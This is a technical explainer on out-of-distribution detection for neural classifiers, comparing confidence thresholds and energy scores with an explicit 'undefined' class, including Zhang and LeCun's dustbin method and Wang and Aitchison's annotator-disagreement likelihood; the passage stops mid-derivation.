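# An explicit "undefined" class in a classifier's likelihood for out-of-distribution detection

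## Softmax classifiers, undefined labels and confidence thresholds

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list of K labels, called the training classes. For example, a neural network might sort photographs into cats and dogs, while networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, commonly choose among a thousand labels. In use, a classifier also receives inputs unlike anything in its training data, such as a photograph of a radio, a scan of a patient with a new disease, or a cat drawn in ink. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not come from the distribution of the training data. OOD detection is the task of recognising these inputs so that a person or another program can deal with them.

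One way to detect inputs outside the training classes is to leave the classifier unchanged, compute a confidence score from its outputs, and reject any input whose score falls below a cutoff. Another is to add a label meaning that none of the training classes applies, and train the network to predict it like any other. Names for the extra label include undefined, none, dustbin, background and reject. Both approaches start from the softmax.

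### From logits to a likelihood

The last layer of a classifying network outputs one real number for each class, called a logit. Logits may be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the logit of class k for input x. Suppose a cat-or-dog network outputs 4 for cat and 1 for dog. The exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, so the network gives 95.3% to cat and 4.7% to dog. Only the difference between the logits matters, so 14 and 11 would give the same percentages.

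Training adjusts the network's weights so that the labels in the training data receive high probability. The usual loss for one example is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y\mid x)$, where y is the label that an annotator gave. With logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, the loss is 0.05 if the label is cat and 3.05 if it is dog. The sum of these losses over independent examples equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the observed labels together. That probability, as a function of the weights, is the likelihood, so minimising cross-entropy is the same as maximising likelihood. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show that a training step raises the logit of the correct label, more strongly the further that label's probability is from one, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its label's current probability.

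The softmax denominator sums over only the K training classes, so the K probabilities sum to one for every input. When a classifier trained on cats and dogs is given an image of a radio, the probability of cat can fall only if the probability of dog rises, because "neither" is not a possible outcome. The closest output to a refusal is an even split, which is also the correct output for a blurred animal that is equally likely to be either. The likelihood also has no term for the radio, because every image in the training set must have a label from the list.

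Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat-dog classifier may confidently mislabel an airplane if the airplane happens to have some feature that separates cats from dogs. Training rewards the classifier for learning features that distinguish the K classes, but not for learning features that distinguish animals from aircraft, however obvious that difference is to a person.

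### Four kinds of difficult input

The term "out-of-distribution" covers inputs that call for different treatment, and it leaves out one kind that people often confuse with them.

Some inputs have no defined label. In *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, Wang and Aitchison (2021) give the example of a radio, for which the question "cat or dog?" is nonsensical. An annotator who must answer anyway can only pick at random, even if they are a world expert on radios.

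An object of an unseen class differs slightly, because the question put to the classifier has a correct answer that is missing from its list of classes. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of an automated diagnosis system that encounters a new disease. The arrival of new classes is usually called semantic shift. One undefined label can cover both the new disease and the radio, since none of the K training classes is right for either, but a hospital will want to add the disease to its list. Whether a class is new can also be debatable. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, point out that CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, includes trucks and automobiles but not the pickup trucks found in CIFAR-100. A network trained on CIFAR-10 that labels a pickup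 "truck" has not made much of a mistake.

A cartoon cat shown to a network trained only on photographs is a familiar class in an unfamiliar style. This is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking inputs to labels does not. The cartoon is out-of-distribution, yet one of the network's labels is still correct for it. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, counts such images as in-distribution because the classifier ought to label them. Test sets often mix changes of style with changes of class. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) observe that when an ImageNet network has to reject photographs from the scene collection Places, both the classes and the look of the images change, so a good result may be partly due to the look. For this reason, *ImageNet-OOD* (2023)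 introduced a test set that keeps changes of style to a minimum.

The last case is a hard input that has a right answer, such as a scan on which a tumour is difficult to see. It may come from the same distribution as the training scans. Wang and Aitchison distinguish this problem, known as classification with rejection, from their own. A system should refer the scan to a specialist because the answer matters and the specialist may be able to get it right. Referring the radio would not help in this way, because it has no right answer.

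An undefined label is therefore correct for the radio and the new disease, but wrong for the cartoon cat and the scan. A low-confidence rule does not separate these two pairs, because any of the four inputs can produce low confidence.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The older distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty divides these cases differently. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if we knew the true distribution $p(y\mid x)$ perfectly, for instance because two classes overlap. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that distribution, and it should shrink as training data accumulate. This wording is close to that of *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two together. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, illustrate both with a classifier of handwritten digits. A scrawl halfway between 1 and 7 causes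 aleatoric uncertainty, while a picture of clothing causes epistemic uncertainty because the training data contain no information on how to handle it.

On that account, the radio should be a case of epistemic uncertainty, but Wang and Aitchison call it aleatoric. They write that a human annotator has no doubts about the radio's degree of "cat-ness", and that the randomness comes from the forced choice. The two descriptions are compatible if they refer to different things. A network that was never trained on radios lacks data on how annotators would label one, which is epistemic uncertainty. The annotators' answers would still split at random however many were collected, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. It is risky, though, to expect a network trained only on cats and dogs to reproduce the annotators' even split when given a radio. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford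 Smith et al., 2024) lists Wang and Aitchison among papers that make tenuous assumptions about how uncertainty divides on unseen data. The criticism is reasonable when the training data included no radios or similar objects.

For models that average over many plausible settings θ of the weights, a standard formula separates the two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]+I(y;\theta)$$

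H is entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin. The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The right side adds the average uncertainty of the individual weight settings (aleatoric) to the information that the label would give about the weights (epistemic). If two equally plausible settings both give a photograph a 50% chance of showing a cat, the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50% and the total is still one bit, but about 0.92 bits are epistemic. Bickford Smith and colleagues caution that with finite data these terms only estimate how much uncertainty more data would or would not remove, and that the estimates can be badly off.

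Li and colleagues object to relying on epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection at all. With unlimited training data on cats and dogs, only one setting of the weights would remain plausible and epistemic uncertainty would vanish, but a radio would still be out of distribution. When they trained the final layer of a network on airplanes, dogs and trucks with an approximate Bayesian method, detection of other objects got worse as the training set grew.

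### Rejecting inputs by a threshold

The simplest detector uses only the largest softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, and it is still used as one. The system keeps the label of any input whose largest softmax probability reaches a cutoff and rejects the rest. The radio, with 95.3% for cat, passes a 90% cutoff, so the system labels it a cat. Raising the cutoff to 96% would reject the radio, but also every real cat and dog whose two logits differ by less than about 3.2. No cutoff on this score can separate the radio from a cat whose logits also differ by 3.

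The energy score keeps information that the softmax throws away. It is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits:

$$S(x)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$$

Liu and colleagues define the energy as the negative of this quantity, with an optional temperature that rescales the logits, so a high score means low energy and a familiar input. The radio's score is 4.05. A cat with logits of 14 and 11 has the same softmax probabilities but a score of 14.05, so a cutoff of 10 would separate the two. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so the subtraction cancels much of the useful signal. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gave softmax confidences of 1.0 to an image of the kind it was trained on and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, while the energy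 scores were 11.19 and 7.11. The formula is still commonly used, for example in *TriScore* (2026), which first subtracts from each logit its average over in-distribution data to remove consistent differences between classes.

Both scores are post-hoc, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes as working on a finished model without changing its parameters. A user needs the trained network and a cutoff. Liu and colleagues choose the cutoff using only in-distribution data, so that a high fraction of those data, such as 95%, is accepted. Both scores are convenient because they don't require outliers.

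### AUROC and FPR95

A comparison of detectors should not depend on one arbitrary cutoff. The most common measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the chance that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more OOD than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, which many papers report as 50% and 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that swapping which group is the positive class doesn't change the AUROC if the sign of the score is also reversed.

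FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, lacks that symmetry. It is the share of negatives that the detector misclassifies when the cutoff is set so that it correctly recognises 95% of positives. Wang and Aitchison, like Hendrycks and colleagues before them, count outliers as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged as outliers when the detector catches 95% of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, count in-distribution inputs as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted as in-distribution when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

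The two can differ widely for the same detector. Suppose it scores 100 cats and 100 radios, with 90 of the radios below every cat and the other ten above every cat. A cutoff that accepts 95 cats also accepts ten radios, so the FPR95 is 10%. A cutoff that rejects 95 radios must reject five of the ten that score above every cat, so it also rejects every cat and the FPR95 is 100%. The AUROC is 0.9 either way.

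Wang and Aitchison, and Bitterwolf and colleagues, both tested Outlier Exposure, which trains a K-class network to give equal probability to every class on outliers. Both used CIFAR-10 as the training classes and house numbers as the unseen test. Wang and Aitchison report an FPR95 of 19.43%, and Bitterwolf and colleagues report 9.58%. The training outliers differed, but the two figures would not be directly comparable even with identical training, because they are percentages of different groups. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers that cite one another but switch between conventions for calculating FPR95 without explanation.

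### How well thresholds work

Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the maximum softmax probability is a poor measure of confidence but ranks in-distribution inputs above out-of-distribution ones fairly well. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, so a 90% cutoff would accept much of it. Real digits usually scored even higher, and the AUROC for separating them from noise was 90%. The AUROC was 95% for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, but only 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, which are written in similar prose.

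Pearce and colleagues report a range of 75% to 99% across image datasets and network designs, and add that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically improve on it by only 1 to 5 points. They explain that a deep network filters for the features of its training classes. An unfamiliar image usually lacks those features, or has them in odd combinations, so the final layer responds weakly. This also helps explain why the energy score and the largest raw logit, which are both sensitive to the strength of that response, tended to do best in the comparison by Wang and colleagues.

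The gain from the energy score depends on the measure. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the score cut the average share of outliers accepted at the 95% cutoff from 51.0% to 33.0% across six outlier sets. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the sets, textures and house numbers.

Detection is worse with ImageNet's thousand classes. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks with several scores based on logits, including the energy score, and on average more than 60% of outliers passed the cutoff that accepts 95% of ImageNet images. They trace the errors partly to ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes. The network rightly has low confidence in any single label for these, so a threshold flags them as outliers, and the AUROC for telling them from images of new classes was only about 0.6. The other errors come from outliers that received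 confident labels, such as a set of striped textures, which the scores detected little better than chance. In both cases the score measures uncertainty about which of the K labels to give, whereas the user wants to know whether any of them applies.

### Giving the undefined label a logit

An undefined class makes that second question part of the model. The softmax now runs over K + 1 logits. Keep the radio's 4 for cat and 1 for dog, and let the undefined logit be 6:

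| Label | Logit | Exponential | Without the undefined label | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 54.6 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Dog | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Undefined | 6 | 403.4 | – | 87.6% |

The most probable label is now "undefined", so the system can reject the radio without a separate cutoff. Cat is still about 20 times as probable as dog, because the ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on their own two logits. The extra label reduces the probability of each training class by the same proportion, so excluding it and rescaling the rest returns cat to 95.3%. The probabilities can therefore represent both that the radio is very probably neither animal and that, if it were one of them, it would very probably be a cat.

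The undefined class also changes the likelihood, because a radio labeled "undefined" can now be a training example like any other. Its loss is $-\log 0.876$, or 0.13. A real cat with the same three logits would have a loss of 2.13, and the training step would lower the undefined logit and raise the cat logit. The model therefore has to learn to raise the undefined logit on outliers and keep it low on cats and dogs, using the same loss that trains it to separate cats from dogs.

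If the network had produced an undefined logit of −2 instead of 6, the classifier would still have given the radio a 95.0% probability of being a cat, and the extra label would not have helped. Whether the label helps therefore depends on how the network sets the undefined logit. The network can compute it with a separate set of learned weights (a free extra logit), hold it constant (a fixed extra logit), or calculate it from the probabilities of the training classes (a tied extra logit). Only some versions are trained on outliers.

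## Zhang and LeCun's three ways to label data "none of the above"

In *Universum Prescription*, first posted in 2015, Zhang and LeCun (2017) trained the same image classifiers with a free extra logit, with a fixed extra logit, and with no extra logit but a target of equal probability for every class. This is the clearest early comparison of the three methods. They wanted to reduce errors on ordinary test images, all of which belong to one of the training classes, rather than to detect OOD inputs. They hoped that a large supply of pictures marked "none of the above" would act as a regulariser, keeping the network from fitting accidents of its training set.

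Zhang and LeCun call the labelling trick "by no means a new idea". In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), Dhamija, Günther and Boult trace the fixed logit to a 1990 paper on handwritten characters by Ofer Matan and colleagues, including LeCun. Matan's group noted that a softmax can give a class a high probability even when its logit is low, so they added a constant to the denominator. The constant increases the loss on training characters with low logits, and it reduces every class probability when no logit exceeds it. They already interpreted the constant as an output for "none of the above". In *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"* (1993), Bromley and Denker used a related idea and gave a digit recogniser examples of things that are not digits.

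### Three targets for an unlabelled image

In statistical learning theory, "universum" means unlabelled examples that come from the same domain as the training data but belong to none of the classes. Researchers had used such examples with support vector machines. Zhang and LeCun applied the idea to deep networks, assuming that only a negligible share of the unlabelled images belongs to a training class. At each training step, they draw an unlabelled image with probability p, which is 0.2 in the main experiments, and a labelled image otherwise.

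Their formulas use scores for which lower is better, so a class with score h has a probability proportional to $e^{-h}$. Setting $f=-h$ gives ordinary logits. With the energy score $S(x)=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}$, the loss for an unlabelled image under equal probabilities, which they call uniform prescription, is

$$L_{\text{uniform}}(x)=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k\mid x)=S(x)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}f_k(x)$$

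This is smallest when all K logits are equal. The "dustbin" method instead widens the last layer by one output, $f_{K+1}(x)$, which has its own learned weights, and assigns every unlabelled image to it:

$$L_{\text{dustbin}}(x)=-\log\frac{e^{f_{K+1}(x)}}{e^{f_{K+1}(x)}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}}$$

The "background" method replaces the learned output with a constant c:

$$L_{\text{background}}(x)=-\log\frac{e^{c}}{e^{c}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}}$$

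Zhang and LeCun write the constant as τ, with $c=-\tau$, and always set it to zero, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator. Labelled images keep their usual loss under uniform prescription, but the other two methods include the extra term in the softmax denominator for these images too. Zhang and LeCun did not try a tied extra logit, which depends on the probabilities of the training classes.

### The undefined probability and the energy score

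Let $u(x)$ stand for the undefined logit, whether free or fixed. The K training classes contribute $e^{S(x)}$ to the denominator, so dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{u(x)}$ gives

$$P(\text{undefined}\mid x)=\frac{e^{u(x)}}{e^{u(x)}+e^{S(x)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(x)-S(x))}}=\sigma\big(u(x)-S(x)\big)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns any real number into a probability. The radio has an undefined logit of 6 and an energy score of 4.05. The difference is 1.95, and its sigmoid is 87.6%, the same probability the softmax gave.

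With a fixed logit, u is the same for every input, and only S varies. The sigmoid is an increasing function, so the undefined probability ranks inputs in the reverse order of the energy score, and detectors based on either one have the same AUROC and FPR95 on a given network. If u is zero, the radio's undefined probability is only 1.7%, but a cat with logits of 14 and 11 gets less than one in a million. A cutoff of 1% on the undefined probability would separate them, just as a cutoff of 10 on the energy score does.

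If u varies with the input, it can add information that the energy score lacks. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows this without retraining the network. It measures how far an image's features lie from the directions in which the training features mostly vary, rescales that distance to the typical size of the largest logit, and adds it to the softmax as an extra logit. The resulting probability ranks images by the new logit minus S. On BiT, an ImageNet network, ViM's AUROC averaged 90.9% across four sets of outliers, against 86.6% for the best earlier detector in the comparison.

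### What the likelihood adds

A fixed logit is equivalent to the energy score for a finished network, but training with an undefined class produces a different network. Adding the same number to all K logits changes the energy score but not the ordinary cross-entropy. The number can even differ from image to image, as *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) points out. Two networks could therefore have the same class probabilities, and so the same likelihood, but rank outliers quite differently by energy. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) calls the shift an "extra degree of freedom" and uses it to model the distribution of the images themselves.

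Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training nevertheless raises the energy score of training images. It often does, but only indirectly, by spreading the logits apart. If a training step could change the logits directly, it would raise the correct one by exactly as much as it lowered all the others combined, leaving their average unchanged. In a real network the logits share weights, so their average can change, but the loss does not depend on it.

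An undefined class makes the loss depend on that level. For a training image with label y, the loss splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(y\mid x)=\underbrace{S(x)-f_y(x)}_{\text{ordinary cross-entropy}}+\log\big(1+e^{u(x)-S(x)}\big)$$

For an outlier, the loss is $\log(1+e^{S(x)-u(x)})$. Together with the last term above, this is the standard loss of logistic regression, a two-way classifier, for predicting whether an image belongs to any training class, with $S-u$ as the score. Training therefore pushes $S$ above $u$ on cats and dogs and below $u$ on outliers, while the ordinary cross-entropy still separates cats from dogs. With $u$ fixed at zero, an outlier with logits of 4 and 1 has a loss of 4.07, while one with logits of 14 and 11 has a loss of 14.05, even though the ordinary softmax gives both the same class probabilities.

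Fixing the undefined class's logit ties the K training-class logits to an absolute level. With a free logit, training constrains only the differences among the K + 1 logits, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. That shift does change the energy of the K training classes, so the undefined probability is a safer score for a network with a free logit. Uniform prescription, like ordinary training, leaves the level undetermined because its loss depends only on differences between the K logits.

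Training on outliers can also change which features the network computes. RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II*, an overview of detection methods, gives the example of a classifier of jungle, desert and snow scenes that keeps only the average colour of each picture. Its last layer could not distinguish a white house from snow, so no threshold could separate them. If the training outliers included white houses, the loss would be high until the network learned a feature that distinguished them from snow.

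### Test errors

Zhang and LeCun ran their comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and STL-10. For the two CIFAR datasets, they took unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images, the collection of 80 million small photographs from which both datasets were drawn. CIFAR-100 has two sets of labels, 100 fine ones and 20 coarse ones. For ImageNet, they used images from a larger ImageNet release, leaving out any category that was a training class or contained one. STL-10, which covers ten kinds of animals and vehicles, comes with 100,000 unlabelled images, and they also tried it with Tiny Images. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified.

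| Training classes | No unlabelled data | Equal probability | Free logit (dustbin) | Fixed logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.02 | 7.59 | 6.66 | 8.38 |
| CIFAR-100, fine labels | 37.58 | 36.23 | 32.84 | 40.57 |
| CIFAR-100, coarse labels | 22.74 | 23.42 | 20.45 | 24.97 |
| ImageNet, top guess | 34.39 | 34.61 | 33.67 | 34.69 |
| ImageNet, top five guesses | 13.68 | 13.70 | 13.35 | 13.84 |
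| STL-10 with Tiny Images | 31.16 | 30.15 | 27.96 | 30.38 |
| STL-10 with its own unlabelled images | 31.16 | 36.54 | 36.58 | 38.95 |

The free logit reduced the error in every row but the last. The reduction was small on CIFAR-10, 36 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test images, but nearly five percentage points on CIFAR-100 with fine labels. Equal probabilities reduced the error in only two rows and the fixed logit in only one, so the paper's introduction overstates their results when it says that all three methods improve test error.

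Its conclusion makes the narrower claim that all three methods reduce the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. That gap can shrink without test error falling. On ImageNet, the fixed logit cut the gap from 24.20 to 21.26 points only because training error rose from 10.19% to 13.43%. Test error also rose slightly.

Zhang and LeCun also offer a theoretical argument based on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can match random noise. Requiring the same output for all unlabelled images restricts the functions, which lowers their complexity on the mixture of labelled and unlabelled data. A bound extends this benefit to the labelled task if p is at most one half, but it loosens as p grows, by a factor that rises from 2 to 6. In a separate experiment with a smaller network, raising p narrowed the gap at first, but beyond some point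 training collapsed and both errors rose. The argument applies equally to all three targets, because each prescribes a constant output, so it cannot explain why the free logit did better than the rest.

### Unlabelled images that show the training classes

With STL-10's own unlabelled images, all three methods raised the error by more than five points. Zhang and LeCun blame the data, since nothing guarantees that these images exclude the ten training classes. Stanford's description of the dataset lists bears, rabbits, trains and buses among the unlabelled images "in addition to the ones in the labeled set", so training classes such as cats and trucks are probably there too.

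If an unlabelled photograph shows a cat, the likelihood still uses "undefined" as its correct label, so training lowers the cat logit on an image where it should be high. STL-10 has only 500 labelled cat images to offset such examples. The equal-probabilities method has no undefined label, but it did about as much damage as the free logit (36.54% against 36.58%), so a false target is enough to do harm in either form.

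Replacing the unlabelled images with Tiny Images lowered the free logit's error to 27.96%. This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because the replacement set is also 800 times larger, and Zhang and LeCun say that size probably matters too. Tiny Images also contains pictures of the training classes. Zhang and LeCun call it an ideal source for the CIFAR experiments because the CIFAR images are a tiny fraction of its 80 million, but that fraction leaves out other pictures of the same classes, such as other photographs of cats. They must be assuming that such pictures are rare enough to be harmless.

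### Why the free logit did best

Zhang and LeCun believe that the dustbin class won because it has parameters of its own, "which makes it adapt better on the unlabeled samples". They did not test this, and even with the extra parameters, a dustbin-class network can express exactly the same predictions as a background-class network. Subtracting $f_{K+1}(x)$ from all K + 1 logits of a dustbin-class network leaves the probabilities unchanged and makes the undefined logit zero. Each of the other logits is still a weighted sum of the same features, so the result is a background-class network with c = 0.

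The advantage must therefore lie in how training reaches those predictions. Suppose there are 100 training classes, every logit starts at zero, and the network sees an outlier. Each of the 101 labels has a probability of about 1%. Training pushes a free undefined logit up with a strength of 0.99 and each class logit down with a strength of 0.01. If the undefined logit is fixed at zero, only the small downward pushes remain, so the gap between it and the class logits grows about a hundred times more slowly. To give the outlier a 90% probability of being undefined, the network must then lower all 100 class logits to about −6.8, while still raising the correct one well above zero on every labelled image. This could plausibly explain the fixed logit's higher errors, though a different learning rate or starting point might have narrowed the difference.

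Adapting to the unlabelled images helps accuracy, but it does not guarantee that the class will recognise other kinds of outliers. Dhamija and colleagues tested this with a free logit, which they call a background class. They trained one network on handwritten digits with Latin letters as outliers, then showed it characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. At a cutoff that let through 1% of these characters, the network correctly accepted and classified 75% of digits, compared with 8% for an ordinary network with a softmax threshold. At a cutoff that let through 10%, the figures were 93% and 90%. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with half of CIFAR-100's broad categories as outliers. With 1% of outliers let through, the extra class raised correct classifications from 23% to 34% when the outliers came from the other half of CIFAR-100, but only from 46% to 48% when they were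 house numbers.

Li and colleagues found a sharper limit when they trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the undefined class. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

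## An undefined label derived from annotators who disagree

In 2021 Wang and Aitchison derived an undefined label from an account of how people build labelled datasets. Several annotators look at the same image, and if they cannot agree on a class, the image gets no label. The network's K class probabilities determine how often that should happen, so the undefined label's logit is a tied extra logit and needs no weights of its own. The undefined logits in Zhang and LeCun's experiments, whether free or fixed, have no such built-in connection to the training classes.

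### Curation and cold posteriors

The annotator model began as an answer to a puzzle about Bayesian neural networks, which average their predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. How much each setting counts depends on its likelihood and on a prior, which describes the weights that seemed reasonable before any data arrived. Researchers found that these networks often predict better when a "temperature" T below one gives the most probable settings an even larger share of the average, an improvement known as the cold posterior effect. At T = 0.1, the log-likelihood counts ten times over, as though ten people had independently given each training image the same label. The effect is puzzling because, if the prior and likelihood are both correct, any such change should make predictions worse.

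Aitchison (2020) argued in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* that cold posteriors arise mostly because the likelihood ignores curation. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told to leave out an image rather than risk including a wrong one, and Alex Krizhevsky, the dataset's creator, then checked every label. For ImageNet, several online workers had to agree before an image was included. A label that survives this process is stronger evidence than one person's opinion. Aitchison simplified this process to a model in which S annotators label an image independently. If they all choose the same class, the image keeps that label. Otherwise its label is "None", and the curators normally discard it.

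Aitchison tested the idea on Galaxy Zoo 2, a set of galaxy images each classified by about 50 volunteers. He took 12,500 galaxies at random and 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most. Lowering the temperature reduced test error by a factor of about three on the high-agreement set, but by only about 20% on the random one. He also used CIFAR-10H, for which around 50 people labelled each of CIFAR-10's test images. A network trained on one label per image showed a strong cold posterior effect, which almost disappeared when he trained on all 50. Fifty labels make the likelihood fifty times stronger, so this second result follows almost directly from the arithmetic, as Aitchison acknowledges. The Galaxy Zoo result is better evidence that agreement among annotators matters.

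Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) later concluded, in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, that the cold posterior effect has several causes. They found no effect on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, when they trained without randomly altered copies of the images. Both datasets are curated, so the curation theory predicts an effect. They then simulated annotators by drawing labels at random from a trained network's probabilities, and kept only the images on which all the draws agreed. The effect appeared when they curated both the training and test images this way, but not when they curated only the training images. They also produced it by shrinking the training set, which gives the prior more influence.

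Those findings weaken the case that curation explains cold posteriors in ordinary benchmarks. They matter less for OOD detection, where the annotator model only has to supply a useful likelihood for images without a label. Aitchison had no such images because the curators had discarded them, and he would have had to average over every image the curators might have seen to account for them properly. Wang and Aitchison use outlier training data in their place, treating each outlier as an image on which the annotators disagreed.

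### The probability of disagreement

Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that a single annotator gives image x the label k. The network's ordinary softmax supplies this number. If the annotators answer independently and with the same probabilities, the chance that all S of them choose k is $p_k$ multiplied by itself S times. They cannot be unanimous about two classes at once, so the chances of unanimity add up, and whatever remains is the chance of disagreement:

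$$P(y=k\mid x)=p_k(x)^S,\qquad P(\text{undefined}\mid x)=1-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x)^S$$

Here S counts annotators and has nothing to do with the energy score S(x).

The undefined probability is highest when all classes are equally probable. For S above one, the function $p^S$ is convex, so the average of the powers is at least the power of the average. The K probabilities average 1/K, so the average of their powers is at least $(1/K)^S$ and the sum of the powers is at least $K^{1-S}$, with equality only when the probabilities are equal. The undefined probability is one minus this sum, so it is at most $1-K^{1-S}$, which is 99.8% for two classes and ten annotators. It is zero for an image that every annotator is certain to call a cat.

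The table gives the undefined probability for two classes. Wang and Aitchison use S = 10 in the current version of their paper.

| Probability of the likelier class | S = 2 | S = 10 | S = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 18.0% | 65.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% |

As the number of annotators, S, increases, the same image is less likely to keep its label, because a single dissenter is enough to remove it. With one annotator, nobody can dissent and the model reduces to an ordinary classifier. S doesn't have to be a whole number, so a network can also learn it. Ten is a plausible value for CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-10H, all of the roughly 50 people agreed on almost half the images, so Aitchison inferred that the effective S might be even larger than ten.

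Requiring unanimity also sharpens the contrast between classes. The radio's cat probability is about 20 times its dog probability, so ten votes for cat are about $20^{10}$, or ten trillion, times as probable as ten for dog. If we considered only images on which the annotators agreed, this sharpening would be the model's only effect. Dividing $p_k^S$ by the total probability of agreement gives a softmax whose logits are S times the original ones, and a network could produce the same probabilities by enlarging its weights. Aitchison therefore insists on the full likelihood, which includes disagreement as a possible outcome.

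### Base rates and the joint objective

The formula implies a particular frequency of undefined images, but the experimenter decides how many outliers to put in the training set. Wang and Aitchison add a parameter c to adjust for this. Write $A(x)=\sum_k p_k(x)^S$ for the probability that the annotators agree. The K + 1 logits are then

$$g_k(x)=S\log p_k(x),\qquad g_{\text{undefined}}(x)=c+\log\big(1-A(x)\big)$$

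and the softmax over them gives

$$P(\text{undefined}\mid x)=\frac{e^{c}\,(1-A(x))}{A(x)+e^{c}\,(1-A(x))}$$

When c = 0, the denominator equals one and the formula reduces to the original. Any other value of c multiplies the odds that an image is undefined by $e^c$. An image with a 90% cat probability and S = 10 has an undefined probability of 65.1%, or odds of about 1.87 to 1. Setting c to −2 multiplies those odds by 0.135, which lowers them to 0.25 to 1 and the probability to about 20%. The same change lowers an undefined probability of 9.6% to 1.4%, but lowers one of 99.8% only to 98.6%.

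Training maximises the joint log-likelihood of the labelled images and the outliers:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{labelled}}\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)+\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{outliers}}\log P(\text{undefined}\mid x_j,\theta)$$

When c is zero, a labelled image contributes a loss of $-S\log p_y$, which is S times the ordinary cross-entropy. An outlier contributes $-\log(1-A)$. For two classes and S = 10, the outlier's loss is 2.35 if the network gives one class 99%, 0.43 at 90%, and 0.006 at 60%. Training therefore pushes the network strongly away from confident answers on outliers, but has little effect once the two probabilities are roughly even. Outlier Exposure also trains the network toward even probabilities on outliers, but it assigns no probability to the event that an image is an outlier.

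In Wang and Aitchison's model, training raises the network's undefined probability on outliers, and a user would consult that same probability to decide whether a new image is an outlier. They present this as the main advantage of their likelihood. With Outlier Exposure, the user has to choose a separate score and a cutoff.

### What the formula adds to a confidence threshold

On an already trained network, the formula adds very little. For any c, the undefined probability falls as A rises, so A alone determines how the detector ranks images. With two classes, $A=p^S+(1-p)^S$, where p is the larger of the two probabilities. For any S above one, this sum rises with p, so the undefined probability ranks images in the reverse order of the maximum softmax probability. The two scores therefore have the same AUROC and FPR95.

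More classes loosen the match only slightly. Since no probability exceeds $p_{\max}$, the largest one,

$$p_{\max}^{\,S}\;\le\;A\;\le\;p_{\max}^{\,S-1}$$

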